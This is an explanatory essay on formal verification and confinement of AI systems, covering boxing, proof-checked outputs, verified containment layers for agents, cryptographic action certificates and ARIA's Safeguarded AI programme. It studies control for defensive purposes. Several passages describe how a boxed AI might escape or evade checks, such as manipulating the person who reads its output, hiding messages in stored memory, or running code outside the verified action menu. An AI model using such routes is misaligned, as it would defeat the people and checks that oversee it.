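An AI that can find one proof may also be unable to show that no other proof comes before it, and the author didn't know how much extra computation an interactive proof would require of the AI. When a reader suggested asking for a proof together with evidence that it was the shortest, Christiano similarly doubted that even a hundred clever people who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could provide such evidence. If a theorem's compact proof fills 76,000 lines, there are far too many shorter texts to rule out one by one, and nobody has shown that an AI could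 act as the prover in an interactive proof of that size. The IP-oracle is more plausible for small problems, where a complete search is nearly feasible anyway.

### Whether confinement is worth having

A program may have every safety property the user specified and still contain text that manipulates its reader. Von Hippel supports formal checks on AI, but raises this problem in *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program*. He writes that if a hostile superintelligence is in a box and you don't know how it will get out, "then you are probably the actuator". An actuator is the part through which a machine acts, such as a motor, and here it is the person who reads the output.

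He sees the same risk in research done by AI, because an influential result can change what a whole society does. An AI could also leave hidden messages in its stored memory for later sessions. One example in the discussion of *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* is a textbook, written by a boxed AI, on how to build a safe AI. A commenter asked how confident anyone could be of noticing a gap covered by "the best hand-waving ever written". Deleting proofs and releasing only computed values would keep most such text away from people, but people would have to read the textbook to use it.

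Some people conclude that nobody should build a system that needs this much confinement. One commenter on Christiano's earlier post wrote that the designers of a box were bound to miss something. Christiano replied that the weak point of his scheme was the test applied to the output, not the box. He didn't favour boxing either, and said he would much prefer that nobody came close to creating a hostile superintelligence. He studied it because people might not control when such a system became possible, and because he thought careful work on boxes would help researchers learn to design safe AI. He also worried that a convincing box might make developers more reckless, but judged this risk smaller than the benefit.

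Dougherty wants to build a box even though he expects an arbitrary superintelligence could escape it. He is betting that strong proof-writing AI will arrive before AI that dangerous, leaving a period when a checked interface could be useful. He regards the interface as one of several layers of protection, each with its own weaknesses.

The first part of this forecast has largely come true. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs running to millions of lines, which no human team could have produced in the same time. It is much less certain how long the useful period will last, because general-purpose models now write these proofs. Further progress is likely to make the same models better at finding flaws in the box and at persuading the people outside it.

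## When outputs act on the world

An imp program can only change variables, so a person decides what to do with its result. But most people who pay for AI also want it to do things like send emails, write files or run a pump. Programmers call these *effects*, meaning changes that a program makes outside its own variables. A checked interface can allow effects safely only if the specification describes them, so the proof has to involve the world outside the computer.

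### Specifying an effect

Suppose a designer adds to imp a command `send m` that emails the message m. The rules of imp describe only how the state changes, so the usual way to give the new command a rule is to put a record of events into the state, here a list called `sent`, and have `send m` append m to it. A user can then write the postcondition "every message in `sent` has a customer's address", and the Hoare rules work as before.

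But a real mail server may reject a message, delay it for a day or deliver it twice, and none of this changes the list `sent`. The guarantee always depended on the assumption that the program runs according to its formal meaning. That assumption now covers the mail server as well as the machine running the program.

Effects also expose a weakness of triples, which describe only the final state. In imp this does little harm, because nothing outside the program depends on the values in between. But `while true do send secret`, which emails a secret document again and again, has no final state and so satisfies every partial-correctness triple. Total correctness excludes this loop but not a program that switches a burglar alarm off and back on before ending. Users therefore need conditions that hold at every step.

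Often the user cares less about the effect than about what it causes. Take a program that fills a water tank by opening a valve for t seconds. The tank holds 100 litres and already contains 60. The program controls only t, but the requirement is that the tank must not overflow, so somebody has to supply a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the program. If the valve delivers 2 litres a second, the model is

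level = 60 + 2t.

An AI can choose t = 20 and prove that the level ends at exactly 100 litres. If the real valve delivers 2.1 litres a second, the 100-litre tank overflows by 2 litres, even though the proof contains no mistake.

A more careful user would give a range for the flow, say from 1.8 to 2.2 litres a second, and require a proof that holds for every rate in that range. The AI must then keep t below 40/2.2, or about 18 seconds. The proof now covers the faster valve, but at the slowest rate the tank ends up with only about 92 litres. The proof still doesn't cover a valve that jams open, because in the model the flow always stops after t seconds.

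### Proving the software in between

The user can avoid modelling consequences by specifying only which actions are allowed. A single proof can then show that the software carrying out the AI's actions allows no others. Moon and Varshney (2026) develop this idea for agents in *Containment Verification*. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, whatever the cause.

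An agent acts through a *framework*, ordinary software that turns the model's output into operations such as reading a file or calling a tool. Moon and Varshney call it the *containment layer*. It gives the AI a fixed set of action types, each with its own arguments. For each action the AI requests, the layer produces a *boundary event*, which is an effect on the outside world or, if the layer rejects the action, an event with no effect.

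The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body. Dafny is told only that the procedure returns an action from the menu, so the proof must hold for every action the type allows. Specialists call this *havoc* semantics. The proof therefore applies whether the action comes from a helpful model, a hostile one or a random number generator, and the AI doesn't have to prove anything.

The safety policy is a condition on the state before a step, the action the AI requested, the event the layer produced, and the state afterwards. Because it applies to every step, it covers runs that never end. It can also limit totals, since the state can include a count of earlier steps.

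Moon and Varshney use two mathematical models of the layer, an abstract one that sets out safe behaviour and a detailed one that describes how the layer operates. Their soundness theorem has two assumptions:

- *Abstract safety.* In the abstract model, every step obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.
- *Refinement.* The two models start in corresponding states. Every step of the detailed model has a matching abstract step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding state afterwards. If the abstract step obeys its policy, so does the detailed step.

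Every step of the detailed model therefore obeys the policy. Any run of the detailed model starts in a state that has an abstract counterpart, so refinement supplies an abstract step to match the first one. The resulting states also correspond, so repeating the argument for each later step builds an abstract run with exactly the AI's actions. By abstract safety, each step of that run obeys the policy, and by refinement, so does the matching step of the detailed model.

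The theorem is about events in a model, so it applies to a running system only if every outside effect available to the AI passes through the menu and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*, and Dafny can't establish it. If the AI could get the computer to run Python code that opens its own network connection, the theorem would remain true but the AI could send data anywhere. A flaw in the operating system could have the same result. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let a program gain privileges it should not have. They recommend running the verified layer inside a sandbox, so that each protects against some failures of the other.

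The guarantee also depends on each permitted action being narrow. If one of them is "run any command on this computer", the layer can satisfy its policy without preventing anything.

### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small open framework that represents an agent's work as a graph of steps, where the action the agent chooses at one step determines the next. Their version has four kinds of action and a policy that lets the agent read files only inside one workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked both assumptions of the theorem and compiled the verified code into Python. When the researchers gave the Python version a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded events only for the permitted ones. They believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

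The AI model, its training and its prompts are all outside the trusted base. What remains inside it is:

- the policy itself;
- the definitions of which abstract states and events correspond to which detailed ones;
- effect exclusivity;
- the code that converts the model's raw output into a typed action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The proof doesn't fully cover the running Python code. It leaves out timing, side channels, hardware faults and what happens when several processes run at once.

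Language models wrote most of the formal material, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens in each of four runs. An AI that can see the code may write a specification that merely restates what the code does, so the researchers hid the code from the step that wrote the safety property. They also made two damaged versions of each proof, one with its substance removed and one with a plausible error, and required Dafny to reject both.

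These precautions did not prevent every error. One of the two test workflows looks up documents to answer questions, and the researchers' standard template had no field for its main effects. In a comparison run where the AI could see the code, it identified the mismatch and left the nearest field empty. The safety condition on that field's contents was true because the field was always empty. The specification passed every test and Dafny accepted the proof, even though nothing monitored the workflow's main effects. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each safety condition applies to something that can happen.

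### Comparing the two kinds of proof

Containment verification and a checked interface for programs divide the work differently:

| | Proof for each output | Proof of the containment layer |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the proof | The AI that wrote the program | The framework's developers, with AI help |
| How often | For every program | Once for each version of the layer and its policy |
| What happens during use | Lean checks a new proof | The layer compares each action with the policy |
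| A typical property | z is the larger of a and b | The agent reads only files in its workspace |

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a single proof that covers all of them soon averages out to a small number of tokens per action, even if it took a few million tokens to produce. If each output needs its own proof, Dougherty's ratio of 1.5 to 4.2 applies every time, and so does the risk that the AI writes a good program but can't prove that it meets the specification. A containment layer never blocks an action for lack of a proof, so it also works with models that are bad at proofs.

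In exchange, the containment layer guarantees less. Its policy can refer to actions, their arguments, events and the state, but not to the meaning of what the AI writes. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation for this reason. For example, a policy may allow emails only to customers, but those emails can still contain lies or messages hidden in the AI's free choices. Requiring a proof for each output doesn't solve this either, since Lean can't check whether a sentence about the world is true. But a proof can establish that a calculation is right, whereas an agent that stays in its workspace may still return the smaller of two numbers when asked for the larger.

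Permitted actions can also do harm in combination. An agent allowed to read customer records and email customers could send one customer's record to another. To prevent this, the policy would have to track which data went into each message, and this is difficult once the data has passed through a language model.

A policy that only forbids things has a further weakness, because a layer that rejects every action satisfies it. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, therefore specifies a system from both sides:

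required behaviours ⊆ possible behaviours ⊆ permitted behaviours.

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right. The system must be able to do everything on the required list and must never do anything not on the permitted list. Being able to do something doesn't guarantee that the system will do it. Guaranteeing that the agent will eventually answer a customer requires extra assumptions, such as that the mail server keeps working.

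A system can combine the two kinds of proof. For example, its menu of actions could include "run this program", with a policy that allows the action only if Lean has accepted a proof of the program's triple.

### Certificates for actions

A containment layer has to check every action against its policy, which is difficult if the policy depends on data the layer isn't allowed to access. For example, a bank may want to know that a purchase keeps a customer within a monthly budget, but the customer may not want to reveal their other purchases.

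Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic certificate to such an action. The method first turns the policy into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false. "Equals" becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose an agent may pay only account 17 or account 42, and only in the currency with code 1. For a payment to account p in currency c, the policy becomes

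(p − 17)² × (p − 42)² + (c − 1)² = 0.

A payment to account 17 in currency 1 gives 0. A payment to account 20 in the same currency gives 9 × 484 = 4,356, so it fails. No term can be negative, so a failure in one part can't cancel a failure in another.

Existing cryptographic methods can then produce a short proof that the agent knows values that make such an expression zero, without revealing the private ones. The receiving system checks this proof before it carries out the action, so it doesn't have to trust the agent or repeat its calculations. It must still trust the cryptography and the software that translated the policy, and the proof doesn't show that the policy was sensible.

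Gabbay has worked out the logic, proved that the arithmetic gives zero exactly when the policy holds, and shown how to encode a recursive calculation. The practical system is still a proposal. Gabbay lists the cost of producing certificates, policy auditing and translator testing as remaining work. Nobody yet knows whether an agent could certify thousands of actions a day at a reasonable price.

Gopinath's work is at a similar stage and describes a hierarchy of components, such as a team of AI agents under supervisors, in which a joint step goes ahead only if each component agrees and the step satisfies their shared constraints. Lean has checked the main theorem, which shows that if every component and supervisor meets its own local obligations, the whole hierarchy meets its overall specification. Gopinath proposes running this as a live system, with many copies of Lean checking steps as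 they happen. That would require a proof that the real software and its outside effects match the model, which nobody has produced. Koomullil's Lean certificates for file operations are further along, because Koomullil has at least tested them on unsafe actions.

### Proof as the only path

Some researchers want to extend proof well beyond software. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) say that proving systems safe is the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. Without a proof of safety, they think a hostile AGI will very likely find a weakness and exploit it. They consider current efforts to align neural networks with human preferences valuable but unable to give this kind of assurance, especially when anyone can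 download a model and misuse it.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose *provable contracts*, secure hardware that checks a formal specification before it lets a device act. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA and spread it with drones. Under the proposal, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each work only when given a proof of safety. Computer chips would run only programs that carry proofs. The hardware could also erase its secret keys if it detected tampering. Neural networks would help to discover algorithms and proofs, but most of the deployed software would be conventional code, because they consider the insides of neural networks too messy to verify.

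The premise about false theorems is right if the checker is sound. But a DNA synthesizer would need a theorem that a given molecule is harmless to people, and that theorem would be about a model of human biology. If the model is poor, the synthesizer could make the virus despite a valid proof. The argument also establishes less than the paper's title suggests. Even if only a proof can guarantee safety, it doesn't follow that anyone can prove the right statement.

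Tegmark and Omohundro recommend starting with problems with clearer specifications, such as keeping intruders out of computers. They say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access without valid credentials. This seems optimistic, because experts have made mistakes in specifying much smaller pieces of software.

### World models and probabilities

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and others published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which covers a wider family of approaches. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) summarize its core in *Provably Safe AI* as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks an AI's plans and actions against both. Stating the world model separately lets people criticize and improve it without changing the rest.

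This approach also allows guarantees that hold only with high probability. Suppose tests show that the tank's valve jams open in at most one filling in 10,000. If nothing else can cause an overflow, the specification can require an overflow probability of at most 0.0001 per filling. Over 365 fillings, the probability of at least one overflow is then at most 3.65%. A system such as a power grid may fail whatever the AI does, so the specification can instead limit how much the AI increases that risk compared with doing nothing.

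The figure of one in 10,000 comes from measurements rather than proof, and it may not hold under attack. Omohundro raises this problem himself in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*. Engineers have good models of how steel beams bend, but an adversary who tampers with their manufacture can make those models false. Omohundro concludes that the formal models must also cover the ways someone could undermine their assumptions. This makes the models larger, and each addition brings its own assumptions.

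### Whether the models can be good enough

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that models of the physical world can't be accurate or complete enough to support guarantees of this kind. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive such guarantees.

Omohundro replied that physics does have such rules for everyday conditions. Together, the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity cover all but extreme settings such as black holes. Engineers already work with precise models at higher levels. He also pointed out that people can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, so nobody needs to verify every possible system.

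The reply about fundamental physics is probably correct but doesn't help much, because nobody can calculate a pump's behaviour from the Standard Model. Engineers instead use simplified models with measured constants. One participant in the discussion objected that these simplifications are specific to each application and that no general method connects the levels. Another defended Omohundro, arguing that physicists know what they leave out at each stage and why it doesn't matter, but still thought the critics were probably right about formal verification.

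A proof needs only bounds that are certain to contain the true value, like the range of flow rates for the valve, rather than exact predictions. But bounds tend to widen as calculations get longer. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a simple method that treats the two copies of x as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. Omohundro expects powerful provers to find much tighter bounds. His critics doubt that this will work for large systems, where keeping track of every dependence can take exponentially long.

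Another objection is that the specification would have to model whatever the output might affect. A programmer can prove that a program behaves as its user wants, but it is much harder to prove that the program never sends an innocent-looking request that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. That would require a model of every server the program might contact. Similarly, proving that a DNA sequence is safe would require a model of the human body.

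Omohundro proposes securing the things that might be attacked. If the database server is proven to handle every request safely, the sender doesn't need to prove anything about the request. This is a good solution for software that people can replace, though he admits that the transition would be hard because older systems would stay vulnerable in the meantime. The approach doesn't extend to biology, since nobody can replace the human body with a design that is easier to verify.

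Among other projects, Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest building a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, which would test the dispute on a small scale. Even for a lock, the specification is difficult to write, because someone has to define picking. A commenter asked whether the definition would cover an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro accepted that any such proof holds only for a given class of attackers. He would separate the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that stores the correct pattern, so that an attacker could learn nothing by probing.

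Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a sceptic, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that the lock would not succeed. To win, the supporter needs a verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026, and expert lockpickers must then have tried and failed to open the lock by the end of 2027. The supporter later put the chance of meeting the timetable below 10%, because no relevant project had started. This is little evidence about whether such a lock is possible, but it suggests that physical projects of this kind have been slower to start than work on AI proof-writing.

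### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started and Nora Ammann now directs. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use AI with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials. Its backers hoped this would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks the AI's proposals before they take effect.

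In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that this plan changed because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

Rapid AI progress led ARIA to cancel one large part of the programme, an £18 million competition to choose an organization that would train AI to work with ARIA's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to think the competition would more likely than not end without a winner, because ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the required skills. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs.

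ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Developers did make it openly available, and ARIA decided that defending computer systems was more urgent. Projects already under way could finish, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

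ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. Between three and six teams will build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, they build for six weeks, a separate team attacks the result for a week, and they spend the last week reviewing what happened. ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete, the designers may have overlooked a way in, and part of the trusted base may fail in practice. The first deadline was 1 July 2026. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now reviews further applications in quarterly batches and has not yet announced the successful teams from the first round.

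ARIA argues that proof is particularly suited to defending against what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks made only by sending bits through wires. Here the possible inputs are known and the system is a program, so the world model can be nearly exact. The category leaves out phishing, tampering with suppliers and physical side channels, and ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The best precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew, ran formally verified software and withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. This is strong evidence that verified software can resist intruders in a real machine, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove a helicopter will fly safely.

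The change of plan does not settle the argument in Dickson's favour. ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons, not a failure to model the physical world, and it still pays for research on that problem. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project on certifying AI agents in the world, and the goal in the revised thesis is models that combine software, physical processes and several kinds of uncertainty. But because ARIA dropped the funding round for physical applications, the programme will produce less evidence about whether such models work in practice.

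### Pure functions and layers of defence

Dougherty makes much weaker claims for formal confinement than Tegmark and Omohundro make for proof. He limits the guarantee to *pure functions*, which compute a result from their inputs and do nothing else. He treats proof as one layer of defence among several.

For the water tank, a pure function would take the current level and return how many seconds to open the valve. Its specification is simple arithmetic, and the proof doesn't cover how the water behaves. An engineer has to supply the figure for maximum flow, 2.2 litres a second, but can look at the answer before anyone opens the valve.

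That safeguard disappears if the engineer connects the program directly to the valve. Whether the tank overflows then depends again on how the valve behaves. A verified containment layer could help by closing the valve after 18 seconds whatever the program returns, though only the engineer's measurements show that 18 seconds is safe when the tank starts at 60 litres. An overflow pipe near the top would carry away the excess water even if the measurements, the program and the proof were all wrong.
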